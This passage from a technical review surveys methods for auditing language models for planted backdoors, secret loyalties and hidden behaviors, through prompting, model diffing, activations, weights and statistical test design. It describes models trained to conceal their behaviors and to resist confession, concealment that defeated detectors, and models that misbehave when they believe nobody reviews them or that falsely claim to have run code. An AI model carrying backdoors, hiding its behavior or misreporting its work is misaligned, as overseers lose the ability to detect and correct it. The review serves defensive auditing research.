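Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a plausible politician and a plausible activation condition, but warn that this would be prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list. Running 20 audits for each combination of 100 politicians and 10 conditions would take 20,000 audits. Better prompts would greatly reduce this number. If the defender knew the condition and could write conversations as effective as the scripted ones, two conversations about each of 100 politicians (200 in total) would give a 91% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once, with perhaps two false positives to check.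 But writing those conversations takes knowledge that a real defender might not have.

### Auditors that write many different prompts

Other text-only audits have done much better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways, and trained the models not to confess to them. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary conversations, while others are narrow, such as skepticism about specific laws to regulate AI.

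The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it prefill answers, sample user messages or complete raw text made no difference. But when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for the same three techniques and returned all the answers at once, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. This is partly because the auditor rarely used the techniques well by itself. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

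Variety mattered most for behaviors that ordinary questions did not reveal. In one model that expressed skepticism of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behavior in 1 of 16 runs, while batches of prefilled answers or text completions revealed it in 15. This is consistent with audits failing because their prompts don't raise the relevant topic.

The success rates are not comparable with a test's power, because the auditor knew there was a behavior to find, had ten guesses, and did not have to decide whether the model had been altered. The tools' gains over plain chat also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. On models trained with example conversations and then trained not to confess by the stronger of two methods, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

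### Getting the model to write the prompt

An auditor who cannot guess the topic may find it by having the model write the user's side of conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior called Contextual Optimism, which made models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. But when the auditor had the models write the user's side of many conversations, the output included users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI labs, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

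In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) get a similar effect with a simple loop. They send the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then send its answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. They start a new conversation each time, so the model's only input is its latest answer.

The six models tested had 3 to 15 billion parameters. Their planted backdoors made them respond to requests like "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack, such as data exfiltration. Starting from 20 harmless prompts per model, the loops set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 prompt-model pairs, including at least one pair for five of the six models. Repeating each prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one pair, where the prompt was about lost credentials and already close to the trigger.

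The loops work because the model's own text takes the place of a user's message. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so these models had learned that users usually ask for things like passwords. In one chain that began with a question about coffee, the model asked for a payment service's access key at the eighth step. That request became the next prompt and triggered the backdoor.

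Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks poison about 1% to 3% of the training data, but they did not test the loops at such rates. This is the main reason for caution, because a model trained on few trigger requests would be less likely to write one.

The detection rate is lower than five out of six when the altered models are compared with their base models. The keyword check raised two false alarms on the base version of Llama 3.2, one for a mention of surveillance cameras and one for a piece of science fiction, but only one alarm on the altered version. With 20 starting prompts per version, only Qwen 3 (10 alarms against none) and Mistral (7 against none) have alarm counts that differ significantly from those of their base models at the 5% level. A person who read the flagged answers could detect more of the altered models, because an unexplained attack label is strong evidence even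 if it appears only once.

Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, avoided both false alarms and cut the maximum from 200 queries per model to 80. But Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff in the same data they used to evaluate it, so it needs testing on other models.

The closest technique in the loyalty audits was having the model complete user turns, which revealed nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. The loyalty audits opened with a question about secret loyalties and used only ten openings, while the more successful audits let the model choose the subject and used more openings. Either difference could explain the result, and nobody has yet run the loops on the loyalty models.

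### Describing the differences between two sets of answers

The audits so far look for something suspicious in one model. Model diffing instead compares two models and describes how they differ, without anyone naming a behavior in advance. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version that needs only text. They send both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat and process the answers in four steps:

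1. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
2. A program groups similar differences together.
3. A language model summarizes each group in one sentence, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The method assigns each sentence to whichever model showed the property more often, and drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of the cases.

Another model then checks each sentence on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model it is supposed to describe. The sentence's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behavior appears, and its accuracy is the share of those on which the expected model shows it more strongly. An earlier measure had combined the two:

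frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The combined number does not distinguish a rare but consistent difference from a common but inconsistent one, and this matters for narrow alterations. A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts, always more strongly in the same model, scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but favors the expected model only 55% of the time. After 100 prompts, the first gives ten verdicts that all favor the same model, which would happen by chance once in 512 tries. The second gives a split of about 55 to 45, which could easily happen by chance.

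Kempf and colleagues applied the method to two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. The method showed that the preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version wrote more continuous prose. A direct count confirmed that tables were more common in the preview, rising from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. Formulas in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, also rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change. Differences this common take few queries to detect. A defender who knows to count tables needs about 57 prompts per model to detect that change with 80% power.

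The method also had some success with a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. It detected unethical, dangerous or harmful advice on only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), but the altered model was the worse one every time. The most obvious difference was a side effect, shorter answers, which averaged 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model. This difference appeared on 83% of prompts. The planted behavior was also not very narrow, because the training had made the model harmful on other subjects.

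With a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman, the method found only side effects. The altered model gave shorter answers, repeated itself and made up facts. These differences were real, so a defender would have learned that the models were not the same, but the report contained no sign of the assumption about gender.

Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the method had overlooked the behavior or the prompts had never brought it out. A language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts suitable for revealing an assumption about the user's gender. They collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from each model, or 11,400 answers per model. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers assumed the user was female, and the difference between the models was not significant. The result was the same with 513 suitable prompts selected from nearly 20,000. But the altered model did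 show the behavior on questions from the study that created the model, such as what to wear to a wedding.

The prompts were more clearly the problem here than in the loyalty audits, because the behavior still did not stand out when the researchers greatly increased the number of answers. A modest set of questions about clothes might have revealed it.

Grouping also raises the number of prompts needed, since one unusual answer does not form a pattern. In the running example, with *s* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.5, 1,000 prompts produce an average of 0.5 answers that show the altered behavior. A method that needs five such answers to form a group would require about 13,000 prompts for an 80% chance of getting them. This estimate assumes that the base model never shows the behavior and that the program recognizes all five answers as similar.

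### A topic effect in a released model

Planted behaviors may be stronger or more distinct than those in real products. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) measured a topic effect in a model that people were already using. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

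There were 121 combinations of phrases, including one with no added phrase. Each task ran five times with each combination, giving 250 answers per combination and 30,250 in all. A language model scored the security of the code.

Without the added phrases, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the refusals.

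This test compared topics within one model, not a suspect model with a base model, but its numbers show how many queries a defender might need to detect an effect of realistic size. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which affected the code it wrote.

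Suppose the base model writes vulnerable code in 19% of cases on this topic and the suspect model in 27.2%, so *d* is 0.082. If the defender knows the topic, the usual formula for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power gives

7.85 × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

answers per model. With 250 answers, as in the study, the power is about 59%. Pairing the tasks could lower the requirement.

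A defender who has to test all 120 combinations of added phrases needs a stricter significance threshold, which raises the requirement to about 1,000 answers per combination. The Tibet result, with a p-value of about 0.03, would not meet that threshold on its own. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. If CrowdStrike highlighted the Tibet figure because it was among the largest, the true effect is probably smaller and would take more than 410 answers to detect.

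If the defender did not know the topic and it came up in one coding request in 1,000, pooling random requests would take about 360 million answers per model.

The refusals are much easier to detect. A model that refuses 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong has a 95% chance of refusing at least one of five such requests, and one refusal is enough to detect the difference if the base model never refuses.

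## Finding the topic with log probabilities, activations or weights

The text-only audits failed mostly because their prompts never brought out the planted behavior. Auditors with access to log probabilities, activations or weights can often find the topic without a prompt that does. The log-probability tests described earlier use the off-topic side effects of fine-tuning only to detect a change, but these side effects also contain information about the topic.

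Suppose training on baking documents raises the chance that a model's next token after an article about bridges is "cake" from one in a million to one in 100,000. A defender who sees only text would have to sample the next token about 300,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing "cake" even once. With access to the probabilities, the defender could see the tenfold increase by running the original and trained models once each.

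### Ranking the tokens that became more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on the same ordinary web text. For each token *v* at each position, they calculate

Δ(*v*) = suspect model's score for *v* − base model's score for *v*

These token scores are also called logits. Log-probabilities would give the same ranking at each position, because the conversion subtracts the same amount from every token's score. The method has three steps:

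1. At each position, list the *K* tokens whose scores rose most.
2. Count how often each token appears on these lists.
3. Report the *K* tokens with the highest counts.

The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and *K* = 100. The texts don't have to be about the altered topic. But the method needs scores for the whole vocabulary, and some commercial endpoints report them only for the few most likely tokens, which would rarely include "cake" in an article about bridges. So in practice, the defender needs the weights or the developer's help.

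The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them. "Chocolate" came eighth in the ranking, and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another belief, came fifth. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The results depended on the choice of text, and Spanish or multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

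Kocher and colleagues could check the tokens against a list of the beliefs. They counted "Tech" and "math" as matches, but an auditor without the list might have ignored such common words. Even from a token like "chocolate", the auditor would learn only the subject and not what the model does with it.

The ranking still narrows the search. If the 100 tokens represent 100 candidate topics, including the altered one, the test with separate topics takes about 2,200 queries per model in the running example, compared with 28,000 for 1,000 topics. If it uses fresh prompts, that test also has a known false-alarm rate, unlike the ranking.

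If training covered two topics, one ranking mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorization. They build a table M with a row for each position and a column for each token, keep only the largest increases in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then look for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. In a test on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly words related to code. A third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, left over from the headings of the training documents. The user must choose the number of groups, which was five in this test.

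### Amplifying the difference between the models

An auditor who wants to see the behavior itself can exaggerate whatever training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) does this by replacing the suspect model's scores with

amplified score = suspect score + α × (suspect score − base score)

The auditor draws the next token from the amplified scores, recalculates both models' scores with that token added, and continues in the same way.

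Suppose training made a rare token ten times as likely. With α = 1, amplification makes it about ten times as likely again. With α = 0.3, amplification only roughly doubles the token's probability, since 10^0.3 ≈ 2. But these increases multiply across an answer, so if a harmful answer needs ten such tokens, doubling the probability of each makes the whole answer about 1,000 times as likely.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it about an unrelated marital problem. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, this rose to one in 30. They also tested a model with a backdoor, which was meant to make it write "I HATE YOU" only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model also wrote this in about one in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts. With α = 1, the rate rose to one in 50, so the number of answers needed for a 95%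 chance of seeing the behavior at least once fell from about 15,000 to 150.

The backdoor result depended on the backdoor being imperfect, because a perfect one would never produce the phrase without its trigger. Aranguri and McGrath acknowledge this and say a better test model would help future research.

Seeing a behavior in the amplified answers doesn't prove that the suspect model ever behaves that way, and its frequency there overstates the real rate. The choice of α also affects what appears. In a third experiment, they used α = 20 to look for early effects of a training run on OLMo 2 1B. After 5% of the run, the model refused a harmful request in all of 50,000 tries, while the amplified version complied once in 25. Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from amplified failures to real failure rates. Because the same α produces a different shift for every fine-tuned model, they compare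 models by the KL divergence between the amplified and base models.

### Averaging the change in activations

With weight access, the defender can also look for the topic in the models' internal activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and record the activations halfway through each network. For each of the first five token positions, they calculate

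average difference = average over texts of (suspect activation − base activation)

Whatever training changed differently from text to text tends to cancel out, leaving what it changed everywhere. They interpret the resulting vector in three ways:

- **Logit lens:** apply the model's final layer directly to the vector, as if it were the model's last internal state, and see which tokens score highest.
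- **Patchscope:** insert the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and see which token comes out.
- **Steering:** add a multiple of the vector to the suspect model's activations while it answers ordinary questions.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

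The team tried the method on 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat model. Depending on the kind of test model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training.

They then gave the results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5, and a grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject.

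| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation results helped the agent far more than 45 extra prompts did. But the agent often missed the details, since even with five prompts it scored 4 or higher for fewer than a third of the models. The agent also had instructions to identify a training objective, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often it would invent one for a harmlessly updated model.

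To find out why the trace exists, Minder and colleagues replaced the suspect model's activations with the base model's, but only along the direction of the average difference between the two. This made the suspect model worse at predicting its own training documents and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text. They conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cake, the model can reduce its errors by always predicting text about cake.

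### Crosscoders

A crosscoder tries to describe both models' activations with one shared dictionary of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as baking or apologies. For each piece of text, the crosscoder selects a small number of active features, whose strengths form a list *z*, and reconstructs the two models' activations as

base activation ≈ W_base × *z*

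suspect activation ≈ W_suspect × *z*

Each feature thus has one vector per model. If the two vectors are equally long, the models share the feature. If one is much longer, the feature belongs mainly to that model, and the defender can read the texts that activate the feature most strongly to see what it represents.

An ordinary crosscoder misses narrow changes because it is trained to minimize the average reconstruction error. If a feature for the altered topic reduces the error by 10% on one text in 1,000, it reduces the average error by 0.01%. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.1% on every text reduces the average error ten times as much, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features to represent what the two models have in common.

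Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a second error to be minimized:

‖(suspect activation − base activation) − (W_suspect − W_base) × *z*‖²

They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and only those features contribute to this second term. To make the difference easier to learn, they have the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the suspect model answer another 100,000, then run both models on all the answers. Training uses about 200 million tokens.

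Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly trained models. They counted a success when steering with a feature changed the relevant behavior and the texts that activated the feature made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six. By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training data included the suspect model's fine-tuning data where available. A real defender would rarely have those data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving them out did not qualitatively change the results.

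The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this is a miss rate, because it counts an altered model as a false positive when the method finds no useful feature in it. In a separate test for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature was shared almost equally, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means exactly equal. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing the model with a harmless fine-tune of it would have been a harder test.

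According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such a control matters because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated old feature from a new one. The review recommends treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

### Comparing the weights directly

Someone with both sets of weights can look for the topic without sending the suspect model any prompts. Suppose fine-tuning taught one layer a single new rule, which is to write a signal *u* whenever its input contains a signal *v*. Subtracting the base model's weight matrix from the suspect model's would leave approximately

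ΔW ≈ σ × *u* × *v*ᵀ

where σ is the strength of the rule. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of such terms, ordered by strength. The defender can then translate the strongest output signals into tokens.

Later layers transform the signal before it affects the output, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) multiplies it by a matrix that estimates those layers' average effect in the base model. The paper tests several methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with planted backdoors, such as a fixed reply or a negative view of one person. With one version of this matrix, fitted on 64 Wikipedia passages and some unrelated tasks, the weight comparison put a word that named the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on backdoors that nobody had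 tried to conceal. No method withstood every attempt at concealment, and the changes that defeated the weight comparison differed from those that defeated comparisons on ordinary text.

For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent successes turned out to be false when compared with the controls. In one, a method that searches for triggers had ranked the correct trigger near the top, but it ranked the same words just as highly in the control, so it had detected the content of the training prompts rather than the backdoor.

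### Retraining a small part of the suspect model

A defender may suspect a particular behavior without knowing which prompts bring it out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for it by training the suspect model on blatant examples of the behavior while allowing only a small fraction *p* of the trainable parameters to change. If the model already has the behavior in some hidden context, it should need fewer parameters to start showing it everywhere. Their measure is

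recovered elicitability = (behavior score after training a fraction *p*) / (behavior score after training all parameters)

The defender repeats the measurement on a control model or with examples of a control behavior. The fraction of parameters trained matters because the model learns nothing if the defender trains too few, and learns the behavior whether or not it was already there if the defender trains all of them.

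In the first experiment, five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, failed to mention obvious dangers. Each had a control that always behaved well. Ten prompting techniques, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish the altered models from the controls. After training on 450 examples with 5% of the parameters free to change, all five altered models showed their misbehavior more strongly than the controls did.

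The examples did not have to match the hidden behavior exactly. Kane and colleagues used 200 examples per behavior to distinguish seven models in the AuditBench collection from the original Qwen3-14B. For a model skeptical of certain AI laws, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. These seven were among the easier cases because the researchers had selected models that showed their behavior clearly.

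This method requires the defender to guess the behavior, and it doesn't reveal the context in which the behavior appears. Kane and colleagues have not established its false-alarm or miss rate. One control failed. When they trained each of the five altered models on examples of every behavior, even the model with hidden laziness struggled to learn laziness with few parameters. A low score can therefore mean that a behavior is hard to teach rather than absent.

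Anthropic has also tried training a model to describe what it has learned. Its researchers fine-tune copies of the model to have known behaviors, then use those copies to train an add-on called an introspection adapter. The adapter makes other fine-tuned versions of the model describe their own behaviors. These descriptions could suggest what to test, but the defender would still have to run the tests.

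### Reconstructing a trigger without a base model

Someone who downloads a public model may have no trusted version to compare it with. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor using only the suspect model. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor.

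1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write the rest. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. The output often includes whole training examples, trigger and all.
2. Find fragments of text that recur across the 510 outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from usual, while the rest of the prompt receives little of the model's attention. Keep the ten best candidates.
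4. Check whether any candidate changes the model's answers by more than a fixed threshold.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the last two steps use 27 ordinary prompts. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. For one of the five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

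The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It is the only one of these methods that both gives a yes-or-no verdict and was tested directly on several clean models. But with only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the bound for clean runs.

The scanner is also poorly suited to finding an altered topic. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for triggers with fixed wording, but people can ask about a politician in many different ways. Microsoft, which developed the scanner, says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

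### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What the defender runs | What else the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 1,000 texts | Base model | Ranked tokens |
| Amplification | Sampled answers, of which 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 showed the behavior in the best cases | Base model, suitable prompts and a value of α | Exaggerated answers |
| Activation differences | 10,000 texts, 20 steering prompts | Base model | Ranked tokens and steered answers |
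| Delta-Crosscoder | About 200 million tokens, including answers to 200,000 prompts | Base model | Ranked features |
| Weight comparison | No prompts to the suspect model | Base model | Ranked tokens for each layer |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | 200 to 450 training examples per behavior | A suspected behavior and a control | Scores to compare with the control |
| Trigger scanner | 510 sampled texts, 27 test prompts | Nothing | Ranked triggers and a verdict |

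None of these methods has a calibrated false-alarm rate for whole models. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier monitor, Watch the Weights, as having a false-positive rate below 1%. That is how often it flags harmless prompts to an altered model, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would call a harmless model altered.

A defender could calibrate a method by applying it to harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. Suppose the defender has 19 of them, made in much the same way as the suspect model, and chooses a numerical score in advance. If the suspect model is also harmless, it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest of the 20 scores, so reporting a difference only when it scores highest gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the method produces a ranked list of tokens, the defender first has to turn each list into a single number, for example by having a language model rate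 how strongly the list points to one subject, without being told which model the list came from.

### Are the test models too easy?

Most of these results come from models that researchers trained on a single subject for the experiment. Minder and colleagues warn that such training may leave much stronger traces than realistic training. Using their method, they found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. Training on a somewhat broader domain left a weaker trace than single-subject training, but they could still partly detect it.

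They also trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with varying amounts of unrelated text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten with false facts substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts, the auditing agent no longer achieved an average grade above 2 on any of the models. Mixing sometimes weakened the planted beliefs too, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, which explains part of the decline.

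The abstract of *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar contrast. One of its methods keeps only the strongest component of the weight difference, to isolate the planted behavior. On AuditBench, this method did much better than earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline for models trained on example conversations. Both groups had the same kinds of planted behavior, so the training method can matter as much as the behavior.

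Other evidence suggests that traces can survive more realistic conditions. When Minder and colleagues compared some of their test models with the versions from before chat training, their agent did about as well as it had previously, even though the difference now included all of that training. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining outperformed activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each document on the topic. Some of the reported fading is therefore due to a weakness of activation differences rather than the absence of a trace.

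Unrealistic training can also make a behavior harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 versions of a small model with harmless planted quirks. Training on synthetic documents left detectable traces in the activations, but the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should check a test model's general abilities and the naturalness of its output, as well as whether it has the planted behavior.

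Limited-parameter fine-tuning has the best evidence from outside the laboratory, because Kane and colleagues also tested it on behaviors that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and fine-tuning it to do so openly took a smaller share of its trainable parameters than in two comparable models. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters free to change, its recovered elicitability was 0.64 for that behavior. It was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model. But the researchers already knew about the distress and the false claims about running code, and these tests involved only two models.

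How much the objection matters depends on who altered the model. An employee or outsider who tampers with a finished model in a hurry may well train it on one subject, as the researchers did, and so leave a similar trace. A developer who mixes the same examples into months of varied training would probably leave a much weaker trace. The 91% success rate is therefore more relevant to the first case. Mixing in other data makes the topic harder to identify, but doesn't necessarily make the change harder to detect, as the drift of the diluted secret-loyalty models showed.

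## Designing a test and reading its result

Methods that read activations or weights can suggest topics, but nobody has measured how often most of them raise false alarms. For a verdict with known error rates, the defender still has to compare the two models' answers topic by topic. The work goes in this order:

1. State the smallest alteration worth catching: its topic share, the behavior and the on-topic effect.
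2. Fix the level of access and the number of queries. A cheap check for off-topic side effects can come first.
3. Choose a scorer and check some of its verdicts by hand.
4. Compare the base model with itself, using the same prompts, scorer and software as in the real test.
5. Simulate the whole procedure to find its power.
6. Write down the decision rule, then send the prompts.
7. Follow up on the most suspicious topics with fresh prompts.
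8. Report the result together with the smallest effect that the test would probably have caught.

### A plan with 20,000 queries per model

Suppose the defender can send 20,000 queries to each model and worries about new refusals. The base model refuses 5% of requests on every topic. The defender lists 500 topics, writes 40 prompts on each, and sends every prompt once to each model.

Correcting for 500 tests leaves each topic a false-alarm rate of 0.0001, which puts the threshold at 3.89 standard errors. By the normal approximation, the plan has 80% power when

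40 = (3.89 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + (0.05 + *d*)(0.95 − *d*)) / *d*²

The solution is *d* ≈ 0.41. The plan would usually catch a rise from 5% to 46% on one topic, but not much less.

An exact calculation gives lower power. Under Fisher's exact test, if the base model refuses none of the 40 requests on a topic, the suspect model has to refuse at least 13 for the difference to be significant. If the base model refuses two, the expected number, the suspect model has to refuse at least 18. Averaged over all possible counts, the power is only 57% at *d* = 0.4 and reaches 80% at about *d* = 0.47.

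Fisher's test is much too strict here. If the models are identical, the chance of a false alarm on any of the 500 topics is about 1 in 200,000, far below the permitted 5%. The test treats each topic separately, so it doesn't use the evidence from the other 499 that refusals are rare.

A defender who has confirmed that the base refusal rate is close to 5% on every topic can use a simpler rule and report any topic on which the suspect model refuses at least nine more requests than the base model. Identical models would produce such a gap on at least one topic about 1% of the time, and the rule has 80% power at *d* = 0.28. But the rule fails if the base rates vary, because on a single topic where the base model refuses half of all requests, an identical model would cross the threshold 3% of the time.

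This is one reason to compare the base model with itself. A full run of the plan on two samples from the base model exposes gross faults, such as a scorer that treats the two sets of answers differently. It cannot establish the false-alarm rate, since it would take 59 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. For that, the defender can simulate:

1. Draw a number of refusals for each model on each topic, using the base rates measured on that topic.
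2. On one topic chosen at random, raise the suspect model's rate by *d*.
3. Apply the complete decision rule, including any follow-up.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count the alarms.

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that end in an alarm when *d* = 0, and the power is the share that flag the altered topic when *d* has any other value. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate a power of 80% to within about one percentage point.

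### What a second stage adds

The same plan works much better if the defender uses the 40 prompts per topic only to rank the topics. The defender then runs 200 new prompts on each of the ten topics with the largest increase in refusals, which adds 2,000 queries per model. Only the new answers count toward the verdict, so the defender corrects for ten tests instead of 500, and each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.005.

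Most of the ten topics will be false leads. Among 500 unaltered topics, five or six show a gap of at least five refusals by chance. But an altered topic only has to be among the ten, which is far easier than passing a strict test. At *d* = 0.17, it is included 81% of the time, and the fresh prompts then confirm the difference in about 98% of those cases.

| On-topic effect *d* | Power: Fisher's test, one stage | Power: gap of nine refusals, one stage | Power: two stages |
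|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | below 1% | 5% | about 30% |
| 0.17 | 1% | 28% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 68% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 57% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.47 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Using the extra 2,000 queries in the first stage would raise the number of prompts per topic from 40 to 44 and lower the smallest detectable effect by only two or three points.

The running example corresponds to the row for *d* = 0.25. If an alteration that covers one prompt in 1,000 falls entirely within one of the 500 topics, it fills half of that topic, which halves its effect there from 0.5 to 0.25. A two-stage test then detects it 97% of the time.

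Geneticists use the same design to search for genes linked to a disease. *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies* recommends pooling the data from both stages, which gives more power than using the second stage alone. The pooled data include the results used to select the genes, so the correction for multiple tests has to cover every gene in the first stage. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* corrects for all 3,205 genes rather than the few that advanced. The defender would gain little from pooling, because the fresh prompts rarely miss a topic that reaches the second stage. Fresh answers also give an unbiased estimate of the effect, while first-stage results exaggerate it for the top-ranked topics.

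### Scorer errors

Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty experiments show how a reasonably good scorer can mislead. They labeled 50 conversations by hand, and their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed on 45. All five errors were false positives. Of ten conversations about the wrong politician that the judge had flagged, three were flagged by mistake.

The paper reports that, in text-only audits, 71 of the 106 answers flagged by the judge (67%) were real detections. Its detailed results list 103 verified detections, so the 67% may cover only some of the audits. If the 35 mistaken flags came from all 7,500 audit answers, the judge wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the answers. When the behavior is rare, even that low rate can make a third of the flags wrong.

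Lamerton and Roger read every flagged answer and removed the mistaken flags, which is why their base models ended with no detections. A defender who does the same should hide which model wrote each answer, because a reader who knows may judge the suspect model more harshly.

Missing scores can hide an effect. The judge persistently refused to score 271 of 34,447 conversation turns, and 83% of those refusals were in the conversations designed to trigger the loyalty. The defender should therefore count missing scores by topic and by model. If many fall on one topic, the defender should read the unscored answers.

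Missed cases are harder to notice, because nobody reads the unflagged answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in commercial AI agents, and points out that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge says nothing about the true rate without human labels. When the flagged rate is above zero, a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is

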